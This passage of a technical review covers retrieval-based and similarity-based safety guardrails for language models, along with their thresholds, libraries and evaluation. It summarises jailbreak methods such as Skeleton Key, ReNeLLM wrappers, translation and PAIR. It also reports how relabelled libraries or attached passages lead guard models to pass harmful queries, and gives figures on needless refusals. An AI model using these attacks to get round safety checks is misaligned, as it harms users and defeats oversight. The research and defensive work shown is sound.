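Chen's group tested whether the guard model follows its examples by reversing every label in the CoPro library and removing the explanations. The model would reverse its verdicts if it relied entirely on the examples and keep the same verdicts if it ignored them.

Of the verdicts on safe prompts, 99.49% changed, nearly all from "safe" to "unsafe", compared with only 12.29% of the verdicts on unsafe prompts. Chen's group attributed the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training, which had given the model its own knowledge of what is unsafe.

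One benefit is that someone who got into the library and relabelled unsafe examples as safe would get relatively few harmful prompts through, although 12.29% of the unsafe test prompts is still 1,115 prompts. But an operator can also make the guardrail stricter more easily than more lenient. If the guard model wrongly blocks questions like P2, adding S and similar safe texts may not be enough to correct it. Chen's group name this as a weakness to fix. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because the labels it gave the guard model were plainly false. A truthful safe example close to a wrongly blocked prompt might have more influence.

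### Verdicts that move with unrelated text

The guard model's reliance on its examples becomes a problem when the search returns poor ones. The two tables above suggest that examples from the wrong library can be worse than none. Class-RAG averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no examples in the template, but 0.235 with four examples from the CoPro library, which has little to do with I2P++. On UD, it averaged 0.932 without examples and 0.914 with the CoPro examples.

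*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attaching retrieved passages to a query changes a guard model's verdict. The study used three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned for this job, and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models, which were turned into guard models with a prompt. For each of 6,795 harmful queries from seven test sets, a keyword search found the five most relevant passages in English Wikipedia, and each guard model judged the query with and without them. Attaching encyclopedia passages doesn't make a harmful query safe, so an ideal guard model would never change its verdict.

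On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the queries, ranging from 3% for the steadiest guard model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Most of the changes, 72% on average, turned a correct "unsafe" into a wrong "safe". She's group also had the guard models judge 54,179 replies from eight language models, again with and without the passages, and 8.4% of the verdicts changed. They checked 150 of those changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse.

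One passage caused nearly as many changes as ten, but for Llama Guard 4 the share of changes for the worse grew from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones in Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4. Searching by embeddings instead of keywords made changes less frequent, but many remained.

She's group repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries that sound unsafe, and about 14% of the verdicts changed. This time two thirds of the changes were corrections, from a false alarm to "safe". Harmless encyclopedia text seems to make a "safe" verdict more likely whether or not the query is harmful.

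Two simple ways to stop attached documents from changing verdicts did little. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies. Prompting the guard models to ignore attached documents reduced changes on queries in three of the five models, but raised the share of changes that were for the worse in four.

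Unlike Class-RAG's model, these guard models weren't trained with attached passages, and the passages had no labels or explanations. In a retrieval-augmented guardrail, the examples are also supposed to influence the verdict. Still, the study suggests two precautions. If the answering model works from retrieved documents, the guard model should judge the user's prompt before the software attaches them. And when the nearest stored text is far from the new prompt, it may be safer to show the guard model no examples. That requires a minimum similarity, which Class-RAG doesn't have.

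### Cases unlike anything in the library

Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, object to fixed libraries more broadly. They argue that human moderators settle hard cases by recalling similar past ones. A library contains only the cases somebody put into it, so the entry nearest to an unfamiliar post may share its topic but not the feature that decides the case. They add that a model may be unable to use even a good example.

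One of their posts illustrates the first point. It is a harmless complaint that somebody needlessly mentioned that a roommate came from Inner Mongolia. A search of a fixed set of examples returned complaints about landlords from Northeast China, which share the regional theme but are hostile, and the baseline model misjudged the post. CARO's model wrote its own comparison cases, short questions such as why nobody had said Guizhou instead, and judged the post correctly.

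CARO trains a model to write such cases in two stages:

1. For each training post, retrieve the 32 most similar labelled posts. Have DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, write an analysis that compares the post with them. If the analysis ends in the wrong label, ask for another attempt. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the results.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write analyses of each post with and without retrieved examples. Train it to prefer the ones it wrote with them.

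In use, the model has no library. It writes comparison cases from what it learned in training, then reaches a verdict.

The test posts came from a Chinese moderation dataset with five harmful categories and a harmless one. Average F1 scores were:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 without extra training | 64.3 |
| Class-RAG | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on the labels | 84.2 |
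| CARO | 89.2 |

Wu's group highlight a 24.9-point improvement, which is CARO's gain over the untrained model. Its gain over ordinary fine-tuning, a fairer baseline, is 5.0 points. Nearly all the improvement came from the first stage. The second stage added 0.4 points of F1, though it raised the share of answers with an explicit comparison from 93.5% to 99.3%.

A second paper from the same group, *CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026), tested a retrieval pipeline on the same dataset, and it scored well above Class-RAG's 75.5. The pipeline retrieves similar posts, has a separate language model derive a rule from them, and gives the rule to the moderating model. Its average F1 was 86.9, 2.3 points behind Mou and Wu's own method, which trains one model to do all of these steps. Class-RAG trailed CARO by much more. The base models differ (Mou and Wu used Qwen 3), so the scores are only roughly comparable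 across the two papers, but they suggest that a fixed library can work well on these posts if the model gets a rule as well as raw examples. On hate speech in the English dataset Aegis, however, retrieval alone lowered the F1 of Mou and Wu's model from 67.2 to 62.3.

CARO also loses the quick updates that a library allows, because it must be retrained to cover a new kind of attack. Its model writes on average 333 more tokens per post than the base model, while Class-RAG's guard model writes a single token. Wu's group concede that CARO's model may invent misleading comparisons.

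Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, give another reason not to expect too much of retrieval. On a small test set, ordinary retrieval-augmented moderation caught only 44% of the unsafe texts, with both a commercial language model and a local Llama 3. Recall rose to about 56% after they added training texts close to the line between safe and unsafe, made the retrieved examples more varied, and changed the decision rule to favour recall. A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, so the improvement didn't depend on the retrieval design.

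### Showing the texts to the answering model

With retrieved guidance, the answering model sees the nearest texts, so it can give a borderline prompt a careful partial answer instead of blocking it. Chen and colleagues (a different group from Meta's) give the model an instruction to answer safely, then four retrieved examples, then the user's prompt. For P2, one of the four might be U with a refusal. The model would then have to recognise that the refusal applies to fraudsters and that the worried relative should get a real answer.

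The idea is older than Class-RAG. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, retrieved examples from a collection of 42,000 conversations in which someone answers an unsafe remark well. They placed up to ten examples before the new conversation, the most similar first. They mainly used OPT, a family of open models without the safety training that chatbots now receive, and didn't train the models further.

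Showing the model more examples generally produced a larger share of safe replies. On test conversations from the same source as the examples, similar examples worked better than random ones. On a second dataset the advantage was less clear, perhaps because each test conversation there was a single remark, which gave the search little text to match. Human judges compared the replies of a 30-billion-parameter OPT model with and without ten retrieved examples. On the first dataset, they found the replies with examples kinder and more responsible in 71% of cases and those without in 9%, but they found the replies without examples more engaging, by 46% to 35%. On the second dataset, they preferred the replies with examples on both measures.

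The content of the retrieved texts also affects how safely a model replies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this with documents instead of examples. It compared five open models' replies to 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't, and with random harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe replies when the documents included the answer. For example, Ministral 3 answered 26.0% of the questions correctly without documents and 90.7% with documents that included the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave about as many unsafe replies as they did without documents, or fewer, while Phi-4 gave slightly more and Qwen 2.5 clearly more. All five models were safest with random documents.

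None of these documents contained refusals, so the study is only indirect evidence about retrieved guidance. But it suggests that library entries need care when the answering model will read them. If a guideline explains in detail how a fraud works so that staff can recognise it, that text could supply the answer to a harmful question. The same guideline may be fine in a similarity guardrail, where only the encoder processes it.

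### Examples and safety prompts

Most operators already give the answering model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, so retrieved examples have to work alongside it. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how examples interact with two kinds of system prompt. One gives the model a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and tells it to refuse harmful requests. The other gives it the task of providing helpful, accurate and safe responses and refusing harmful requests.

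To each they added either three ordinary questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, or three harmful requests with refusals. They then sent the models the harmful prompts in AdvBench, each in six jailbreak versions, and had a guard model judge the replies. The table gives the share of safe replies with the system prompt alone, in percent, and the change in percentage points when Wang's group added examples:

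| Answering model | Role prompt alone | + ordinary examples | + refusals | Task prompt alone | + ordinary examples | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 90.8 | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

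Wang's group conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but the second claim holds up better than the first. Their average gains for the role prompt (2.0 and 2.2 points) leave out the bottom row, the model that reasons before it replies, while their average losses for the task prompt (6.6 and 8.7 points) include it. With all five rows included, the role prompt gains 0.1 points from ordinary examples and loses 0.9 from refusals. Across their four datasets, the average effect was negative for every combination, from −0.6 to −4.0 points, and the spread between results was larger than the average each time.

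Their explanation is that refusals reinforce the role the model has taken on, while examples draw its attention away from a task instruction. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up, where both kinds of system prompt come before the examples, so the examples should draw attention away from both. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen3's gain of 4.7 points with the task prompt and ordinary examples.

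The bottom row matters most for current systems, since many answering models now reason before they reply. In that row, examples made every combination less safe, and refusals, the kind of example closest to retrieved guidance, reduced safety the most. But the study used the same three examples for every prompt, so we can't tell from it whether examples close to the user's request would have done better, as they did on the first of the datasets Meade's group used. An operator who wants to use retrieved guidance should compare the answering model's replies with and without the retrieved texts, using the service's actual system prompt, and repeat the comparison after changing the model or the prompt.

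## Choosing which texts to store

A similarity guardrail can block only prompts that lie close to something in its library. With the highest-similarity rule, each unsafe text covers every prompt within the angle whose cosine equals the threshold. That angle is about 37 degrees at Arize's default of 0.8 and about 49 degrees at WSO2's default of 0.65. Lowering the threshold widens the angle around every text, including those that already cover harmless prompts. Adding a text extends coverage only around that text, so it is usually the better way to fill a known gap.

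Gaps matter less to a retrieval-augmented guardrail, but they still leave its guard model with unhelpful examples.

### Guidelines or example prompts

Most operators already have a written policy, so the easiest library to build is a list of its rules. Suppose one rule, G, is "Do not help anyone obtain another person's bank details by deception". P1, the request for a message in a grandson's voice, breaks this rule, but the texts have little in common because G is a formal prohibition and P1 is a chatty request about an old woman and her login digits. A trainee's question about the bank's rules on deception might well score higher against G than P1 does. A guard model that receives both G and P1 can work out that P1 breaks the rule despite the difference in wording.

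Nobody seems to have measured this gap on safety prompts. The closest measurement comes from call centres, where software listens to a customer and shows the agent a card with advice when a certain topic comes up. Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Topic Matching in the Wild*, defined each of 173 topics in two ways. One was a list of key phrases, such as "refund" and "money back". The other was a one-sentence description of when the topic applies. They then tested how well different methods matched 2,655 pairs of topic and customer remark to the judgments of human annotators. These are some of the F1 scores, in the standard sense:

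| Method | Key phrases | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 0.721 | not applicable |
| MiniLM encoder | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| E5-base encoder | 0.706 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.740 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.793 | 0.847 |

All six encoders in the study did worse with descriptions than with key phrases, by 0.046 to 0.076, while all four language models did better with descriptions, by 0.038 to 0.093. This would be expected if encoders need stored texts that resemble the input and language models need a clear statement of the rule. But part of the encoders' gap may come from the number of texts rather than their kind. A topic had about 21 key phrases on average, and the encoder's score was the highest similarity to any of them, so the encoder had about 21 chances to find a match, compared with one for the description.

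Software that picks a tool for each user request has the same difficulty. In one case from *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026), a request for amusing memes had a similarity of 0.287 to the right tool, and a tool for polishing text scored higher. Adjusting the right tool's embedding with earlier requests raised its similarity to 0.450, which was enough for it to be selected. An operator can do something similar for a guideline by storing a dozen or so prompts that break it, written in different voices.

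A model that reads rules can also apply them too broadly. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing Qwen3 models a document of 107 safety rules written for the study. When software retrieved rules for every prompt, the models tended to apply irrelevant rules to harmless prompts and refuse them. Letting the model decide when to look up a rule gave a better balance between safety and needless refusals. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe replies on five sets of harmful prompts rose from 68.9% to 96.6%, but needless refusals on five sets of harmless prompts also rose, from 5.1% to 22.7%. Only further training on when and how to use the rules reduced these refusals, to 4.3%.

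An easier remedy is to write the exception into the rule. *SafeHarbor* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, gives a language model a group of harmful queries and a group of harmless ones on the same topic, and has it write a prohibition that covers the first group and an exemption that covers the second. For the bank codes, the result might be G followed by "However, help people who want to recognise or report such a scam." A guard model given that exemption should be much less likely to block P2, the worried relative's question.

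The text used for the search can differ from the text the guard model reads. Class-RAG, for example, searches by the embedding of a stored prompt and also shows the guard model a written explanation. An operator can therefore store example prompts for the search and attach the rule that each one breaks.

### Lessons instead of raw examples

An experiment in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) directly compares short rules with raw examples. The paper introduces EchoSafe, a system for models that take images and text. After each reply, the model writes a lesson of at most 50 words about what was safe or unsafe in the exchange, and EchoSafe stores it with an embedding of the image and the question. For the next query, EchoSafe adds the three lessons with the most similar embeddings to the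 prompt. This is a form of retrieved guidance in which the library starts empty and grows as the model writes lessons.

The test set consisted of unsafe queries and safe near-copies, such as a question about evading taxes and one about lowering them legally. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe queries refused and the share of safe ones answered. Qwen 2.5-VL, the model in this comparison, averaged about 34 without any stored texts. Its scores with them were:

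| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The most similar lessons | 87.9 |
| Random lessons | 80.8 |
| Raw questions and replies | 76.9 |

Choosing lessons by similarity helped, but randomly chosen lessons gave nearly nine tenths of the gain. However, EchoSafe emptied the library before each of the six categories of harm, so even a randomly chosen lesson was about the same kind of harm as the query. The result still suggests that much of the benefit of retrieved text comes from a general reminder of what separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

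The advantage of lessons over raw examples was larger, at 11 points. But the raw examples were the model's own earlier replies, some of them unsafe. A library of labelled prompts with good refusals might have done better. The experiment mainly shows that an operator shouldn't expect past conversations, stored as they are, to teach the model anything useful.

The number of lessons the model received had little effect. In a variant of the test with writing inside the images, the score on two categories stayed between 95.1 and 97.6 with one, three, five or ten lessons. Zhang and colleagues also had a guard model check lessons before they were stored. About 97% were already safe, and removing the rest hardly changed the results.

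On MSSBench, a different set of ordinary chats with images, the lessons made the model much more cautious. It handled 82.2% of unsafe cases correctly, up from 14.2%, but its accuracy on safe cases fell from 96.7% to 66.2%. A library that greatly improves results on one test can still cause many needless refusals on another.

### Why a nearby text may have the opposite purpose

Changing a few words can turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one, and encoders often barely notice. In *Safe-Embed*, a study from 2024, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this with eleven encoders. To put the encoders on one scale, they computed each one's average cosine similarity between random prompts, which was 0.092 for one and 0.721 for another. They then rescaled every similarity:

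normalised similarity = (cosine − random average) / (1 − random average)

A value of 0 means that two prompts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction.

The first test used 250 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, based on XSTest. Averaged over the encoders, the normalised similarity depended heavily on what separated the two prompts:

| What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Normalised similarity |
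|---|---|
| Asking for a historical fact, or for a justification | 0.637 |
| A harmless setting such as a video game, or real life | 0.592 |
| Defining a harmful term, or abusing it | 0.520 |
| Two meanings of the same word | 0.419 |
| A figure of speech, or a literal threat | 0.359 |

Encoders did best when the prompts differed in topic because a word had a different meaning in each. They did worst when the topic stayed the same and only the purpose or setting changed. For example, most placed a question about stealing a car in Grand Theft Auto close to the same question without the game. U and P2, both about texts that ask for bank codes, differ in this harder way.

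For the second test, Kim's group had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a small part of the prompt. They kept the version closest to the original and measured the similarity between the two. Average similarity ranged from 0.571 for an encoder made from the Mistral language model to 0.732 for supervised SimCSE. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large averaged 0.636.

An operator has to convert these figures back to ordinary cosines to compare them with a threshold. For text-embedding-3-large, whose random average is 0.127, the cosine is 0.127 + 0.636 × 0.873 = 0.68. That is above WSO2's default threshold of 0.65, so a guardrail using both would probably block many of the safe rewrites if it stored the unsafe originals. Two other encoders, SBERT-all and ST5-Base, had the same normalised similarity of 0.682, but their cosines were 0.71 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.8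 would therefore block the average safe rewrite with ST5-Base but not with SBERT-all.

The true problem may be worse than these averages. Judging by the example in the paper, where a question about causing someone pain became one about helping someone in pain feel better, GPT-4 often changed more than a small part. Rewrites that stay closer to the original wording would probably score higher.

All of these encoders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may separate the pairs better. More recent evidence doesn't repeat the test, but it also suggests that ordinary embeddings separate safe and unsafe texts poorly. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes them as often mapping XSTest's pairs to nearby points. To separate the pairs, its method joins each embedding to the internal features of a safety model, which can pick up signs of intent such as a request for step-by-step instructions. In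 Kadadekar's tests on responses to the same prompt, similarity to the safe average performed close to chance, and subtracting the unsafe average improved it.

The safe partner that the difference rule needs for each unsafe text, as U has S, also gives a guard model a contrast to reason from. Ordinary traffic is no substitute for labelled texts. If a share π of the traffic is unsafe, its average embedding m is (1 − π)s + πu, where s and u are the safe and unsafe averages, so

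s − m = π(s − u)

The vector from this comparison still points in the right direction, but when 5% of the traffic is unsafe, it is only a twentieth as long as the vector from a comparison with labelled unsafe texts. Random differences between samples can easily hide it. Kadadekar found that unlabelled responses with 5% unsafe content recovered little of the improvement, while a modest number of labelled unsafe responses to other prompts, between 80 and 634, recovered most of it.

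Kim's group also measured what share of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category of harm. The share was high for requests for personal data and for stereotypes, whose prompts tend to sound alike. It was low for disinformation, which ranges from rumours about 5G to spam comments on thousands of websites. A broad category therefore needs more stored texts than a narrow one. The model text-embedding-3-large did worse than the much smaller ST5-Base, so a high rank on general embedding benchmarks didn't predict success here.

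### Safety Context Retrieval: adding examples of a new attack

Safety Context Retrieval, the version of retrieved guidance from Chen and colleagues at Peking University, is a procedure for keeping a library up to date as new jailbreaks appear. It works like this:

1. Collect plainly worded harmful requests and store each with a safe response. The library started with 50,000 such pairs from WildJailbreak, a public dataset.
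2. When someone discovers a new attack, apply it to a small batch of harmful requests. Pair each disguised request with the safe response to its plain version, and add the pairs to the library.
3. For each user prompt, show the answering model the nearest pairs, usually four.

In step 2, the model that writes the safe responses doesn't have to recognize the attack, because it is given only the plain request, which most models reliably refuse.

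Chen's group treated three known attacks as if they were new. Skeleton Key tells the model that it is in a secure research setting and should answer everything, with a warning where necessary. ReNeLLM hides the request inside a task such as completing a table or a piece of code. The third attack translates the request into Marathi. In a preliminary study with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, adding four examples of an attack to the context brought its average success rate below 10%.

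The search also has to pick those examples out of a library that holds 50,000 others. Chen's group measured the share of the four retrieved examples that came from the right attack. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, it was close to 100% once the library held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. It was lower for translation, but they point out that the library already contained other prompts in foreign languages, which could serve the same purpose.

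For the main test they added 100 examples of each attack. The table gives the average success rate of each attack, in percent, for the three models:

| Attack | No defence | Same fixed examples for every prompt | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

Skeleton Key still worked a third of the time against Qwen, so the preliminary study's figure of "below 10%" doesn't hold for it here. In a separate comparison on Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the average success rate was 16.2% with four retrieved examples and 18.5% with two. Since the search finds Skeleton Key examples almost perfectly, the remaining failures must come mostly from models that were given the refusals and answered anyway, which adding examples to the library won't fix.

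The near-perfect retrieval is also less impressive because Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM wrap every request in much the same text, so their prompts resemble one another whatever the user asks for. PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to reword each request until one version works, has no fixed wrapper. Retrieval reduced PAIR's success rate from 33.3% to 15.9%, a smaller improvement than for most of the other attacks.

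Wrappers can also cause false positives. ReNeLLM prompts ask for help with a table or some code, as many honest users do. If the library holds only harmful requests in this form, a similarity guardrail may end up blocking people who want help with tables. An operator who adds an attack should therefore also apply its wrapper to some harmless requests and store those as safe.

The retrieved examples did little harm on ordinary tasks. The models' average score rose from 64.4 to 68.0 on HumanEval (programming), fell from 70.3 to 69.1 on GSM8K (school mathematics), and stayed at 63.3 on MMLU (general knowledge). Individual models' scores changed more. On HumanEval, for example, Llama lost 4.3 points and Qwen gained 11.6, so small changes in the averages probably mean nothing.

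However, these tasks are unrelated to harmful topics. Chen's group didn't test safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, where one would expect needless refusals. The library contains only refused requests, so the answering model would see four refusals, probably about fraud, before P2. An obvious change to try would be adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the library.

### Long prompts need long examples

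A library can also fail because its texts are much shorter than the inputs. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard, which takes a vote among 100 stored prompts, on inputs of up to 6,459 tokens, while the stored prompts had at most 256. On harmful content from Aegis 2.0, the AUROC of the activation score, averaged over two language models, was 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens, 0.682 for medium inputs of up to 1,000 tokens and 0.554 for longer ones. The embedding score did better, with an AUROC of 0.809 on the medium inputs and 0.785 on the long ones.

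The second test was to judge whether an answer matched the passage it was supposed to be based on. The activation score fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.710 and then 0.556 on longer ones. The embedding score was near chance at every length, between 0.46 and 0.56.

Ronchetti gives three causes:

- A language model's activations change systematically as the input gets longer. With Qwen 3.5, the average activations of new short inputs with correct answers had a cosine similarity of 0.840 to those of the stored ones. For long inputs it was 0.255, so kNNGuard was comparing them with a distant part of the space.
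- The MiniLM encoder cuts off everything after 256 tokens. In the passage test the answer comes last, so the encoder never saw it in any of the long inputs.
- One vector has to stand for thousands of tokens, and a single harmful or false sentence hardly affects it.

Input length may not explain the whole drop in the passage test. All the short stored examples came from one dataset, HaluEval, while the long inputs included text from other sources, so the subject matter and style probably changed too.

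The fixes needed no training. The table gives the AUROC on long inputs with harmful content, again averaged over both models:

| Library and scoring | Activations | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one library | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate libraries for short and long inputs | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate libraries, encoder that reads the full text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
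| As above, with a score for each 256-token window | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

In the last row, kNNGuard scores the input in steps of 256 tokens and averages the two highest scores, which helps the activation score a lot. The separate libraries are split by length, and inputs above 256 tokens go to the library of long examples. A single mixed library did nearly as well on long inputs but lowered the combined score on short ones, from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma.

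The most useful result for someone building a similarity guardrail is the old encoder's 0.894 in the embeddings column, which it reached once it had long examples to compare with. That encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, yet its score beat both the combined score and the newer encoder that reads everything. This worked because the harmful topic ran through the whole of these inputs, so the beginning was as revealing as the rest. The set-up would still miss a harmful request at the end of a long story, and for such prompts the windows are worth their lower average score.

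No library fixed the embedding score in the passage test. A false answer can use almost the same words as a true one, and whether it is false depends on how it relates to the passage, so storing more false answers to other passages doesn't help. With a mixture of short and long examples, the activation score recovered to 0.853 on medium inputs, but its best result on long inputs was 0.607. A language model that reads both the document and the answer should do this kind of check.

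### Adding, balancing and retiring entries

An operator can turn these results into a routine. The order matters less than doing all of it, and the numbers are starting points.

1. Go through the written policy and write or collect prompts that break each rule. Store the prompts for the search, and attach the rule with its exemption for the guard model to read.
2. Give each unsafe prompt a safe partner with the same subject and similar words but a different purpose. Wrongly blocked prompts from real users make good partners, since they show where the guardrail goes wrong.
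3. Prefer variety to volume. A few hundred well-spread examples gave Class-RAG most of its gain, and broad categories such as disinformation need more of them than narrow ones.
4. Include long prompts if users send long prompts, and keep them in a separate library if the guardrail uses activations.
5. When a new attack appears, apply it to 8 to 16 different harmful requests and to some harmless ones, and add both groups with their labels.
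6. Before an entry goes live, run a fixed set of labelled prompts through the guardrail with and without it, and look at every verdict that changes. Prompts from this set must stay out of the library, or the test will measure only whether the guardrail recognises its own entries.

A person should read each entry before step 6. Chen's group say their method needs some human oversight because automatically written responses are sometimes poor.

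Retiring entries is easier if each one has a record. *SHE* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, records the harmful and harmless behaviour that each stored safety memory distinguishes, the cases the system blocked and allowed, and the memory's source, status and the system's confidence in it. A prompt guardrail can get most of this from its log of blocked prompts, as long as the log identifies the stored text that triggered each block.

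When an entry keeps blocking harmless prompts, the operator should first add a safe counterpart if it lacks one. If the false alarms continue, the operator can rewrite or retire the entry. Near-duplicates are also worth removing, because in a vote among the 13 nearest texts, several copies of one unsafe prompt can outvote a closer safe one. When a rule changes, the operator should review every entry attached to it.

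Going months without a match is a poor reason to delete an entry, since it may be the only one that covers a rare attack, and keeping it uses almost no resources. Marking an entry as retired and leaving it out of the search is safer than deleting it, because the operator can restore it if the attack comes back.

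## Setting the thresholds

A cosine similarity of 0.80 does not mean that a prompt has an 80% chance of being unsafe, and scores for the same two texts vary widely between encoders.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the difference with six encoders and 1,379 pairs of sentences from the STS Benchmark, a dataset in which people rated how similar two sentences are. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave 24.5% of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8. The encoders varied much more:

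| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86, but the last two give most pairs high scores. Replacing all-mpnet with gte-base and keeping a threshold of 0.8 would make a strict guardrail treat loosely related texts as matches. Thresholds also depend on the encoder when the texts are computer code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats 0.71 as a strong match with BGE-small, but needs about 0.92 with E5-small.

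Software often ships with a fixed similarity threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine programs that act on a cosine cut-off and found values from 0.30 to 0.95. WSO2 defaults to 0.65 whichever encoder the operator connects, and Arize's default corresponds to 0.80.

Tacheny's remedy is to fit a curve that converts each encoder's cosine s to the human scale:

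g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The numbers a and b come from 5,749 other rated pairs and differ by encoder. After conversion, people agreed with 80% to 85% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8, for every encoder. The converted values were less accurate on two datasets rated under different instructions, so an operator would need ratings that match the intended use.

The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of two scores. In the bank codes example, the worried relative's prompt (P2), at 0.79, would stay above the scammer's (P1), at 0.62. In a starker case from Frias, two otherwise similar instructions had a cosine of 0.9608, although one contained "withhold the study drug" and the other "administer the study drug". Conversion makes scores comparable between encoders, but they still measure similarity rather than harm.

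### Collecting labelled prompts

The operator needs prompts from the service's own users, labelled safe or unsafe. Public collections of tidy example prompts are easier to get, but they can make a threshold look much better than it is.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with five jailbreak detectors. One of them, MTK, compares a language model's hidden activations for a new prompt with those for 1,600 stored prompts. The researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. MTK's false alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false alarm rates above 5%.

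The small sample wasn't the main cause, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK thresholds with fewer false alarms. MTK's library also contained Dolly prompts, which contributed to the problem by giving new Dolly prompts unusually low scores. An operator should therefore avoid setting a threshold on prompts from the same source as the library.

Thresholds set on real prompts brought the false alarm rates back to around 5%, but recall fell. With Llama 2, MTK's average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak went from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave 96.5% had also blocked nearly a quarter of the safe ToxicChat prompts.

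Unsafe prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so finding them takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, someone has to read 10,000 to find about 100. The operator can reduce this work by scoring all 10,000, labelling every prompt above a low score, and labelling a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1,500 prompts score above 0.60. The operator labels those and 500 of the other 8,500, and counts each unsafe prompt in the sample as 17. This takes a fifth of the labelling, but one more or one fewer unsafe prompt in the sample changes the estimate of missed prompts by 17. Labelling only the prompts above 0.60 would not reveal any unsafe prompts that scored lower.

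Even with 100 unsafe prompts, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of about 50% to 70%. A false alarm rate of 1% on 200 safe prompts means only two false alarms, so measuring against a strict limit requires thousands of safe prompts.

### Plotting recall against false alarms

For each possible threshold, the operator calculates the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that score at or above it, then plots one share against the other. To find the threshold for a given false alarm rate, the operator sorts the safe prompts by score. With 9,900 safe prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 99th highest score.

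Counting blocked prompts directly is better than reading values off a smoothed curve. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checked the published results of DonkeyRail, a detector that flags an AI agent's reply when it repeats too much of the text the agent retrieved. The developers had interpolated between points on the curve in all 21 configurations, and applying the threshold directly changed the false alarm rate in 19.

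One curve for all unsafe prompts can also hide poor recall on one kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues plotted MTK's recall on SAA, a jailbreak that adds a template and an optimised string of characters to a request. With Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.942, but MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A separate curve for each kind of attack shows where a slightly lower threshold would help a lot and where no reasonable threshold would help.

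### Choosing by cost

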